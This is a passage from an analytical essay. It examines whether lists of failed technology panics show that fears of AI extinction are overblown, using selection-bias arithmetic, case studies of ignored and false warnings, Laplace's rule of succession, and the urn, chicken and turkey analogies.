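| Printing is so dangerous that Muslims must not use it, on pain of death | Credited to two sultans | No surviving source supports the decrees | Invented later |
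| Speed will drive passengers mad | Credited to Bavarian doctors | No original report | Invented later |
| Speed will suffocate passengers | Credited to Lardner | No original statement | Invented later |
| Speed will tear out women's uteruses | Credited to Victorian critics | Story leads back to a modern interview | Invented later |
| Scribes will lose their living | De Strata, scribes of Genoa | Most of the trade disappeared | True but accepted |
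| Printers will multiply errors | Trithemius | They did, and also learned to correct them | True but accepted |
| Printing will spread heresy and revolt | The Church | Reformation, Peasants' War | True but accepted |
| Machines will ruin skilled textile workers | Croppers, handloom weavers | Lasting loss of income | True but accepted |
| Trains will crash and kill | Passengers, inspectors | Many deaths, then brakes and signalling | True and then prevented |
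| Overhead wires will kill people in the street | Mayor Grant, Edison | Deaths, then buried wires and codes | True and then prevented |
| Railway shocks cause hidden nervous injury | Erichsen | Real symptoms, contested cause and extent | Still disputed |
| Machinery will leave workers in general no better off | Critics of the factories | Slow gains at best before about 1850 | Still disputed |

Six of the eighteen, or one third, are plain false alarms. The share rises to six of fourteen, or 43 percent, if we exclude the four made-up fears on the ground that a fear nobody had cannot count either way.

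These figures are rough, because somebody else would split or merge the fears differently and several verdicts could go the other way. If de Strata's Ovid and the tunnels moved to the disputed group, the share of false alarms among the eighteen would fall to 22 percent. If both disputed cases turned out to be false alarms, it would rise to 44 percent. No reasonable sorting of these cases comes close to the "all or nearly all" that premise 2 requires.

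A defender of the argument can use a weaker premise, that society survived all of these harms, reduced some of them, and ended up better off on balance. The history supports that. But railways and overhead wires became safer after people had died, and because others took the warnings seriously.

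## Checking how the examples were selected

Only six of the eighteen fears sorted above were plain false alarms. But even if every story on the usual lists were accurate, the lists would be poor evidence about AI, because they would include only fears that turned out to be wrong.

Lists of failed technology panics leave out fears that proved correct, such as the fear of hydrogen airships. In 1930 the British airship R101 crashed in France and killed 48 people. In 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey and killed 36, and passenger travel by hydrogen airship soon ended. Anyone who had called these airships too dangerous for passengers was right, so nobody mocks that fear today.

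The result is survivorship bias. Old houses seem better built than modern ones partly because the badly built old ones have fallen down. Old fears seem sillier than they were for a similar reason: people no longer think of the justified ones as panics. The fear of asbestos, for instance, is now a safety rule. This bias comes from the compiler's choice of stories, and it would distort the lists even if no technology could threaten human survival. (The claim that our own existence biases the record is a different one.)

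### Does the argument beg the question?

Some critics restate Andreessen and LeCun's reasoning as the "Argument from Overestimation". Its premises are that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies and that AI is a new technology. The conclusion is that people probably overestimate the risks of AI.

The evidence for the first premise is examples such as writing, printing, trains and computers, all usually described as safe. These examples support only the narrower premise that people overestimated the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe, which is true almost by definition. Applying this premise to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe too. The argument was supposed to prove that, so the critics say it assumes its own conclusion.

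The charge of circular reasoning is fair if the list is someone's only evidence, but not if they have read a lot of history, concluded that most alarms fail, and mention trains only as an illustration. In that case, the support for the premise comes from their wider reading, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for that evidence.

Most new technologies are probably safe, as a defender might say, since most inventions are things like zips and ball bearings. But people don't issue warnings at random. If they worry more about explosives than about zips, the technologies they warn about will do harm more often than technologies in general. Existing laws, such as those on discrimination or product safety, may well deal with some of AI's harms as they arise. But a defender who says they will deal with AI's harms in general is making a claim about how regulators will cope with AI, which failed panics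 can't establish.

### The example of coffee

According to the blogger algon33, LeCun has also compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. The best-known fear of coffee was political. In December 1675 Charles II of England ordered the coffee houses closed because he thought his subjects were spreading sedition there, but backed down within two weeks. As algon33 points out, coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café, two days before the fall of the Bastille. algon33 still thinks that coffee houses, like books and looms, did more good than harm.

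Even if the fear of coffee had been completely baseless, that should hardly reassure anyone about AI, because everyone already knew that some fears are baseless. The example refutes only the view that widespread fear proves danger, which few people hold.

The example may be meant to remind the listener of the panics over novels, comic books and video games as well. Someone else can cite tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, which did great harm while too few people worried. All these cases are real, but we can't tell from either list which kind is more common.

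People who worry about AI sometimes argue in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has often told the story of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. Russell uses the story to warn against being sure that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is impossible. The story is a good reply to somebody who claims to be certain. But physicists have also said that perpetual motion is impossible, and they were right. We can't learn from the Rutherford story how often such claims fail, any more than we can learn from the coffee story how often warnings do.

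### What twenty failures can show

A calculation shows how much the selection of examples matters. Suppose there have been thousands of warnings about technology, and we want to know whether 5% or 40% of them proved right. Somebody gives us a list of twenty that all proved wrong.

If the compiler went looking for failures, the list doesn't help us estimate how often warnings are right. There are enough failed warnings to fill it whether 5 or 40 in 100 warnings are right, so the probability of being able to fill it is about 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule the list should leave our opinion unchanged, even if it had two hundred examples.

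Now suppose that the compiler drew the twenty warnings at random, before finding out how any of them ended. The probability that all twenty prove wrong is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36 if 5 in 100 warnings are right, and

0.60^20 ≈ 0.00004 if 40 in 100 are right.

The first number is nearly 10,000 times the second. Twenty random failures would be overwhelming evidence that right warnings are the rarer kind.

Real compilers probably fall between these extremes. A columnist might not deliberately exclude correct warnings but find them dull, so that a correct warning is only a tenth as likely to get onto the list as a wrong one. If 40 in 100 warnings are correct, a list of twenty would still have about a 28 percent chance of containing only wrong warnings. If 5 in 100 are correct, the chance is about 90 percent. The columnist's preference therefore reduces the likelihood ratio from nearly 10,000 to about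 3.

Many compilers say which result they were looking for. The American Council on Science and Health does so in the title of *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Grady and Castro introduce their examples from music as overstated fears, including the fears that radio would destroy the record industry and that sampling would undermine musical artistry. Choosing examples this way is not dishonest, but nobody should use a collection of unfounded scares to estimate how many scares are unfounded.

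Some lists also count warnings as failures too early. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI at the end of a series of predicted disasters that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast that overpopulation would cause hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s clearly failed. But an undated warning of nuclear war could still come true, because the countries that could fight one still have the weapons. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so a writer in 1910 could easily have put asbestos on a list of exaggerated fears.

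### Filling in the missing cases

A fair record must include the warnings that proved right. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report by the European Environment Agency, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when British factory inspectors, among them Lucy Deane, reported that the dust was injuring workers. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. The World Health Organization estimates that past exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year.

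Leaded petrol is another case. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died after exposure to the compound. The following year the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public so gradually that leaded petrol would be nearly universal before anyone noticed. An official committee found no good reason for a ban. Leaded petrol did become nearly universal, and it damaged children's brains for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The Nature Institute lists lead in petrol with tobacco, mercury in fish and DDT among the cases in the agency's second volume, all chosen because people had early warnings but took no preventive action.

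Governments acted on the warning about ozone loss, although PJ Media listed it among the silly fears. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

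CFCs also caused serious harm that nobody had warned about. Midgley, the same engineer, helped develop them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. He demonstrated their safety to an audience of chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Experts had attacked his leaded petrol, which also did serious harm, within a few years, but they welcomed CFCs. Nobody saw the danger to the ozone layer for more than forty years.

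Thalidomide is a similar case. Its German maker began selling it as a sedative in 1957 and advertised it as exceptionally safe. By the time the company withdrew it in 1961, thousands of women who had taken it while pregnant had given birth, or would soon give birth, to children with severe malformations.

Sorting technologies by whether people warned about them and whether serious harm followed gives four groups:

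| | Serious harm followed | Little or no harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| People warned | Leaded petrol, asbestos, CFCs after 1974 | Telegraph wires and drought, jazz and tooth decay |
| Few or no people warned | Thalidomide, CFCs before 1974 | Zips, ball bearings |

A list of failed panics contains only cases from the top right of this table. We also need the top left to find out how often warnings are right. Judging whether a warning is useful evidence requires the bottom row as well, because the likelihood ratio compares how often people warn about harmful technologies with how often they warn about harmless ones.

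Suppose, as a made-up example, that 50 of 1,000 technologies do serious harm, and that people warn about 40 of those 50 and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Someone could then publish 190 accurate stories of failed warnings. Yet 40 of the 230 warnings, or 17 percent, are right, while only 5 percent of all the technologies do serious harm. As with a smoke detector, most of the warnings are false alarms, but a technology that people warn about is more than three times as likely to do serious harm as one picked at random from the 1,000.

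### Checking 88 alleged false alarms

The most thorough attempt to check a list of false alarms comes from environmental regulation. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, covered only ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for cases where regulators had taken precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

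To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later science must have given at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner took that phrase from a scale that climate scientists use, where it means a probability of 67 to 95 percent. They consulted reviews by international bodies first, then reviews by national agencies, and individual studies only where there was no review. A count of the verdicts in their full list of cases gives this result:

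| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution creates risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

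Acid rain is a good example of a risk that critics dismissed too soon, although the loudest warnings about it may have been exaggerated. Two books from the 1990s argued that it posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes or health. In 1996 a US government research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. It added that the damage might spread if pollution did not fall.

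The biggest of the four genuine false alarms was swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Experts expected an epidemic, partly because major outbreaks seemed to come every eleven years and, in their experience, a new strain had always led to one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had the injection, some of them died or fell ill as a result, and the epidemic never came. The forecast was wrong, but Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was a mistake, given what scientists knew at the time.

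Regulators also required warning labels on saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that does not seem to operate in humans. They restricted the irradiation of food, which later reviews found safe for consumers. The fourth case was a corn disease that returned in 1971 but did much less damage than the US Department of Agriculture expected. So only two of the four cases, saccharin and irradiation, involved fears of a technology, while the others involved fears of natural diseases.

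The low total depends heavily on the definition. Hansen and Tickner excluded the MMR scare because no government restricted the vaccine. Yet the claim that the vaccine caused autism was false, and it led many British parents to refuse the injection. Excluding the scare makes sense in a study of needless regulation, but a study of false alarms in general would have to include it.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published the original analysis, *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied there that they had called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Their list of real risks includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which most food-safety authorities consider safe in ordinary amounts. Hansen and Tickner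 admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Hansen and Tickner's figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of false alarms. If all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated alarms turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 47 of 88, or 53 percent. That is too high, because one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. So unless some of their other verdicts are wrong, at most about half of the cases that people had singled out as false alarms fit the label. Of the 88 cases, 28 came from the American Council on Science and Health's collection of unfounded scares. Hansen and Tickner accepted two of those as false alarms and classified six as real risks.

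The 88 cases are a sample of accusations that a warning was false, mostly about chemicals, food and medicines. They show that such accusations are unreliable, but not that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. The agency chose most of its other case studies because they were ignored warnings, so the evidence cannot support that comparison.

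### Fairer samples

A better method is to start from a list that somebody drew up for another purpose, which can include both true warnings and false alarms. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur did this. He took 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971 from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, and judged them a generation later. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names asbestos, thalidomide, cyclamates (a sweetener) and oral contraceptives among Mazur's cases.

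Mazur found that warnings from scientists working in a conventional way at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Even if all the scientists' warnings were true, those from officials and advocates must have been true less than half the time. This gives the optimist some support, and it comes from a much fairer sample than a page of old headlines.

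But the sample is imperfect because it includes only public controversies, which leaves out dangers that companies quietly fix. The verdicts on which alarms were false are also uncertain. Hansen and Tickner credit Mazur as a source for seven of their 88 alleged false alarms, but they accept none of the seven as a genuine false alarm. They call two of them, monosodium glutamate and mercury in fish, real risks.

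Past fears about what new media do to the young seem to support the optimist much better. The psychologist Amy Orben studied these fears in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston. In 1941 Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared some of them to chronic alcoholics. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem. Researchers later asked nearly identical questions about television, video games and social media.

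Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology. Second, politicians promise action and turn to scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start again with crude questions, such as whether radio as a whole harms children as a whole, because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. Fourth, a newer technology arrives before they have useful answers, and the public becomes alarmed about that instead.

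This account partly supports the optimist, because an alarm raised about radio, comics and television alike resembles the bad smoke detector. But Orben also finds that these panics end because people turn to something newer, not because evidence has settled the question. A panic can therefore fade without the fear being proved wrong, though people who compile these lists usually treat the two alike. Orben thinks truly harmful technologies may not exist yet, but that someone will invent them is only "a matter of time".

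None of these studies counts predictions of catastrophe. Some people who worry about AI have called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would ruin society, which could directly answer the argument from past panics. It would record, for instance, whether the people who gave the warning were also building the technology, and whether the claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. Nobody appears to have published such a dataset. Collections of failed technology forecasts exist, but they usually list products that somebody promised by a certain year, so they are evidence about optimism rather than alarm.

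Researchers building the dataset will have to set the rules before looking at the outcomes. They could collect every warning of mass death from a technology that appeared in a few newspapers and scientific journals over a fixed period, then judge each against a written definition of harm. They would also need rules for warnings that are not yet resolved and for warnings that people acted on, as well as separate judges who do not know what result the researchers hope for.

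### What the optimist can still say

The selection objection removes a bad sample from the argument, but it does not show that warnings are usually right. Someone who answers a list of silly panics with lead, asbestos and CFCs has also picked examples because they fit. A list of twenty successful warnings chosen this way has a likelihood ratio of 1, for the same reason as a list of twenty failures.

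A fair sample of past warnings might well support the optimist. Newspapers print alarming stories all the time, and readers forget most of them within weeks. Most warnings drawn at random from old newspapers would probably have proved wrong.

The economic historians Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth (2016) state their conclusion in the title of *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*. It is an informed judgment rather than a count of predictions, but it deserves more weight than a collection of clippings.

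The sample would also include some failed warnings of global catastrophe. In the early 2000s, some writers feared "grey goo", swarms of microscopic machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. Campaigners expected such technology within a decade or so and called for strict international control. Engineers have never come close to building the machines, and few people now worry about them. The forecast failed because the technology never arrived, so its failure tells us little about whether the machines would have been safe.

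The optimist can also count outcomes instead of warnings. People have introduced thousands of technologies, some with loud warnings and some with none, and not one has killed everyone. That record doesn't depend on which examples a columnist chose.

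## Calculating what a record without an extinction can show

Thousands of technologies have been developed without causing human extinction. The usual objection is that this record is irrelevant to AI, but simple arithmetic shows that it is some evidence even if none of those technologies could have killed everyone, however badly people used them. That evidence wouldn't reassure someone who already thinks AI could cause extinction.

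### The simplest calculation

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula for predicting the next result in a series of trials, known as the rule of succession. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it occurs next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). No technology has caused human extinction, so s is 0, and the probability for the next technology is

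1/(n + 2).

The formula assumes that, before the first trial, the underlying risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Each harmless technology makes the high values less probable, and 1/(n + 2) is the average of all the values, weighted by how probable each is after n harmless technologies.

We can also ask how high the risk could be without making our survival very unlikely. If every technology has the same probability p of killing everyone, the probability of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound. Medical researchers often use this shortcut to estimate that if none of 300 patients has a serious reaction to a drug, the true rate is probably below 1 in 100.

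| Technologies without an extinction | Probability for the next one | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Even if we accept every step of the calculation, a list of thirty famous inventions is therefore not very comforting, because it leaves a 3 percent risk, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

Counting more technologies makes n larger and the estimated probability of extinction lower, but there is no agreed way to decide where one technology ends and the next begins. Anyone can therefore get the answer they want by choosing how finely to divide the history of invention. Printing could count as one technology or twenty. The United States has granted more than 12 million patents, and if each counts as a technology, the estimated probability that the next one causes extinction is less than 1 in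 12 million.

The starting assumption matters too. With n = 0 the formula gives 1/2, which implies that the first stone axe had an even chance of causing human extinction. Suppose somebody starts at 1 percent instead, and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen about a hundred harmless technologies. After thirty more, her estimate will be 1/130, or about 0.8 percent, and most of it will still come from her starting assumption.

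The calculation also treats each technology as a finished trial. That is fair for the telegraph, but if people still have a technology that could kill them, they have only survived it so far.

The biggest assumption is that AI is exchangeable with the technologies on the list, meaning that nothing we know about AI gives us a reason to expect a different result. Americans first saw both the atomic bomb and the ballpoint pen in 1945, and the rule of succession would have given the two inventions the same probability of ending the world.

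Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, Laplace used his formula to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. But he added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood why the sun rises.

### Splitting the risk in two

The objection that bicycles and radios could never have killed everyone is an objection to exchangeability. To test it, we need two quantities instead of one. Let c be the share of technologies that are extinction-capable, meaning they could kill all humans through misuse or malfunction. Let r be the probability that an extinction-capable technology does kill all humans. The probability that a randomly chosen technology kills everyone is then c × r.

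From 100 technologies and no extinction, we can conclude that c × r is probably below 3 percent. But many combinations of c and r give a product of 3 percent. Perhaps 3 technologies in 100 could cause extinction, and each of those is certain to. Perhaps 10 in 100 could, and each has a 30 percent chance of killing us. Or perhaps all of them could, but people handle them so well that the risk from each is only 3 percent. Our record is equally probable in all three cases, so we can't use it to choose between them.

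Somebody who believes that AI is extinction-capable needs to know r, and only other extinction-capable technologies count towards estimating it. Thalidomide, the sedative that harmed children in the womb, shows why. Suppose that its maker had tested it on 300 men and seen no serious harm. The 3/n rule would have correctly put the risk to the next man below 1 percent, but that estimate would have been useless to a pregnant woman because nobody in the trial was pregnant.

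If no past technology was extinction-capable, then, the objection is correct about r. We know as much about r as we did before anyone invented anything. If there were k such technologies and we survived them all, we can apply the rule of succession to those alone:

| Extinction-capable technologies survived | Expected r | 95 percent upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 95% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 78% |
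| 2 | 1/4 | 63% |
| 5 | 1/7 | 39% |
| 10 | 1/12 | 24% |

(The bounds here come from the same starting assumption as the averages, since 3/n is a poor approximation for such small numbers.)

The most common candidates are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and experts dispute whether either could kill everyone. If both count, k is 2, and the expected value of r is still 1/4.

The 25 percent figure comes mostly from assuming at the start that every value of r is equally probable, so it does not mean that AI has a 25 percent chance of killing us. The person who started at 1 percent would, after surviving two extinction-capable technologies, be at 1/102, or just under 1 percent. Two cases can therefore hardly change anyone's mind, whether they think humanity handles its most dangerous inventions well or terribly.

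Suppose that 2 of 100 technologies were extinction-capable and neither caused extinction. The rule of succession gives 3/102, or about 3 percent, for c and 1/4 for r. The risk from a new technology we know nothing about is the product of c and r, 0.7 percent. If we then learn that the technology is extinction-capable, the risk rises to 25 percent, 34 times as high. Another hundred harmless technologies would barely change that 25 percent.

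### Bostrom's urn

Writers who distrust the optimist's record usually use an analogy about an urn, a chicken or a turkey. The three analogies illustrate different points, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been various shades of grey. We have not yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". We also cannot put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

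We can also use the urn to calculate the risk from future draws. If 1 ball in 1,000 is black, a hundred draws will include no black balls about 90 percent of the time, so we should expect a clean record of that length. But the next thousand draws have a 63 percent chance of including at least one black ball, because even a small risk from each technology accumulates as a civilisation keeps inventing.

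Bostrom's hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world had far stronger policing or global government than it has now. He considers the question open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The arithmetic supports the latter view, because a clean record is good evidence that black balls are not common but very weak evidence that there are none.

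He goes further when he explains the record by saying, "We have just been lucky." An urn with no black balls would have produced the same record without luck. He supports his claim mainly with a thought experiment about Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed and governments would have resorted to seizing batteries and executing people on the spot.

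In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Szilard could not have known that when he had the idea, so nobody chose the safer outcome. But we can't get a probability from this story, because imagining different physics doesn't tell us how likely it was. Even for nuclear war, a danger that did exist, estimates of the risk differ widely. Bostrom cites a calculation that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it, along with scholars who think the risk was always very low.

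The urn can mislead in two other ways. First, a ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it, but the danger of a technology depends partly on what people do with it. Trains, for example, became safer because engineers gave them better brakes. Second, "black ball" and "extinction-capable technology" mean different things. A black ball by definition brings disaster by default, so in the terms used here its r is close to 1 unless society changes drastically. But that disaster can fall far short of extinction, since Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. AI could therefore be either one without being the other.

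### Russell's chicken

In "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. A modern chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks. If it has been fed on each of 42 days, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 44 chance that it won't be fed the next day.

Russell thought that the more often two things have gone together, the more probable it becomes that they will do so again, though it never becomes certain. This is milder than the lesson people usually draw from the story, that a long run of good results proves nothing. He also thought that a failed prediction does not show that the reasoning behind it was bad. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, can soundly conclude that the next will probably be white, even if it turns out to be black.

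His more useful point is that a probability is always relative to certain data, and that further data may "gravely alter" it. Forty-two feedings make a forty-third probable to someone who knows nothing else. Someone who also knew what happened to the previous flock would give a very different probability. Once we know what the farm is for, we can no longer treat the feeding days as exchangeable. In the same way, a good argument that AI could kill everyone would take AI out of the class of bicycles and radios, however long that class's record was.

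The story is a rigged example, though, because we know from the start how the chicken's life will end. Russell's main example in the same chapter is the sunrise, where the habit of expecting more of the same has served everyone well. We rely on that habit at every meal, since our only reason to expect bread to nourish us is that it always has. The chicken shows that an induction can fail, but to show that the induction from past technology panics to AI will fail, a critic needs some evidence of a danger that would break the pattern.

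### Taleb's turkey

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about risk, retold the chicken story with a turkey in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008). Humans feed the turkey for 1,000 days, and every day its "statistical department" becomes more confident that they care about its welfare. On day 1,001 they kill it. Using the rule of succession, the department would have put the risk of being killed that day at about 0.1 percent.

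Taleb first adds a point about sample size. If something happens once in 1,000 days, he says, we need about 3,000 days of data to learn how often it happens, and if it happens once in 5,000 days, we need 15,000 or more. The 3/n rule gives the same figures. By that rule, we would need about 30,000 harmless technologies, all comparable with the next one, to rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 per technology. Taleb also says that most histories of processes prone to rare disasters contain no disaster, as we saw with the 100 draws from the urn.

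The second addition is the size of the loss. A friend of Taleb bought a package of subprime loans because the past thirty years seemed to show that the trade was safe. By Taleb's count, banks then lost over a trillion dollars in the financial crisis, more than they had earned in their whole history. Counting the good years was the wrong way to judge the trade because it left out how large a loss could be. Likewise, a count of technologies includes the zip and the atomic bomb as one entry each, although the bomb could do far more damage.

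Taleb tells a longer version of the story in *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of his book *The Black Swan* (2007). In his version, the turkey feels safest just when its danger is greatest. The feeding fattens it for slaughter, so each good day brings the end closer. If technology worked like this, our record would be misleading. It could work this way if every success gave people more powerful tools and made them less careful. But that claim would need evidence about technology, which the turkey story doesn't provide.

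A caption in that chapter overstates the case by saying that a thousand days of history tell you "nothing about what is to happen next". In the text, Taleb allows that the turkey can learn a lot from the past, only a little less than it thinks. He also quotes a 1907 remark attributed to Captain E. J. Smith, that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about. Smith went down with the *Titanic* five years later. But thousands of other captains could have said the same and retired safely, and Taleb picked the one who drowned, just as the compilers of failed panics pick the warnings that failed.

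His best point is that the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, who knows the plan. To foresee it, the turkey needed an explanation of Thanksgiving rather than more days of feeding. Nobody has the butcher's knowledge about AI, though people on both sides sometimes talk as if they do.

### What the optimist gets from the record

If the opening objection is right that none of 1,000 earlier technologies could have killed everyone, then technologies that can do so must be rare. By the 3/n rule, they probably make up less than 3 in 1,000. Critics who dismiss the record for this reason can't also assume that AI could kill everyone until others disprove it.

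We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the argument that AI could cause extinction needs to be. If c, the prior probability that a new technology could cause extinction, is 3 percent, the odds start at 3 to 97, and reaching even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32. If c is 3 in 1,000, the ratio must be more than 300. Vivid stories about killer machines don't provide evidence that strong, but such evidence isn't unusual. Someone who carefully compared the atomic bomb with the ballpoint pen in 1945 would have found it within minutes.

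(The starting odds for AI should probably be higher than for a random invention. Few inventions are meant to reason, plan and act without supervision, and it would be odd to start a machine that does these things at the same odds as a zip.)

Most old fears about technology were about something much smaller than the end of the world. None of the eighteen fears about printing, railways, electricity and textile machines was a fear of human extinction. We therefore need to check the optimist's further argument that people have often expected a technology to end the world and were mistaken each time.

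In *On AI Doom*, a blog post from 2026, a writer who felt the pull of this argument went looking for technologies that people had feared as a threat to the whole species. The search was informal, and the post leaves out some candidates, such as engineered pathogens. Adding the "grey goo" of the early 2000s to its examples gives this list:

| What people feared | Who feared it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
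| The first atomic explosion sets fire to the atmosphere | Physicists on the project | They calculated that it would not, and it did not |
| Nuclear war ends human life | Scientists, governments and the public | No such war so far; extinction disputed |
| Modified DNA escapes from laboratories | Biologists | They paused the work in 1974 and resumed it under safety rules in 1975 |
| The Y2K bug brings down society | Newspapers and popular authors | Little went wrong after expensive repairs |
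| The Large Hadron Collider makes a black hole | Members of the public, but few physicists | It has run without harm |
| Global warming runs away and kills everyone | Some activists, but few climate scientists | Warming continues; most experts reject extinction |
| Tiny machines consume all life | Some writers and campaigners | Nobody has built them |

Two of these do not belong, which leaves five. According to *On AI Doom*, the worry about modified DNA was never really about extinction, and the Y2K fear was about the collapse of society. The blogger concludes that only nuclear weapons resemble AI, because only they produced a lasting fear of extinction that experts shared, and finds this precedent not at all comforting.

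The optimist is right that most of the five fears look mistaken. But five is a small sample, and only the fears about the atmosphere and the collider have had a nearly decisive test. If we generously count four as false and leave out nuclear war as undecided, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 6 chance that the next such fear is justified. If we count nuclear weapons as capable of causing extinction, the chance is 2 in 7. These numbers are as crude as the earlier ones and are not estimates for AI, but they show that the record of species-wide fears is far too short to justify dismissing the next one.

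Physicists addressed the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere by calculating whether the reaction could spread. Bostrom quotes their report, published in 1946, which found it "unreasonable to expect" that it could, but also called further work highly desirable. They relied on physics because no list of past explosions could have shown whether the bomb could cause extinction in this way.

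### The reference class problem

We have now put AI into several groups and got a different answer from each. This is the reference class problem. In the classic example, from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, we want to know the probability that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and people with tuberculosis have different death rates, and he belongs to all three groups. Even if all three rates are accurate, we still have to choose which one to use.

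Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects both theories that define probability as a frequency and their main rivals, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. In his view, the only theories that avoid it are too empty to explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears once we accept that an event has no probability on its own, only a probability given a particular description. But he concedes that a practical problem remains, because we still have to decide which description to act on.

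The rule of succession gives the following results for AI in four classes that people use. The first and third counts are only illustrative.

| Reference class | Assumed record | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 0 extinctions in 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Extinction-capable technologies | 0 extinctions in 2 | 25% |
| Prophecies of doom | 0 correct in 200 | 0.5% |
| Human species that met a more capable one | 2 extinctions in 2 | 75% |

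The highest answer is more than 2,000 times the lowest.

Prophecies of doom are a favourite of sceptics. The American preacher William Miller, for example, convinced tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by October 1844. Every such prophecy has failed, so the class seems to give a very low figure. But Miller got his date from the Book of Daniel. If a fear of AI comes from experiments on AI systems, it has little in common with his except the size of the disaster. This class also has the peculiarity that a correct prophecy of extinction could never appear in anybody's records. (Whether we should correct for that is a separate question.)

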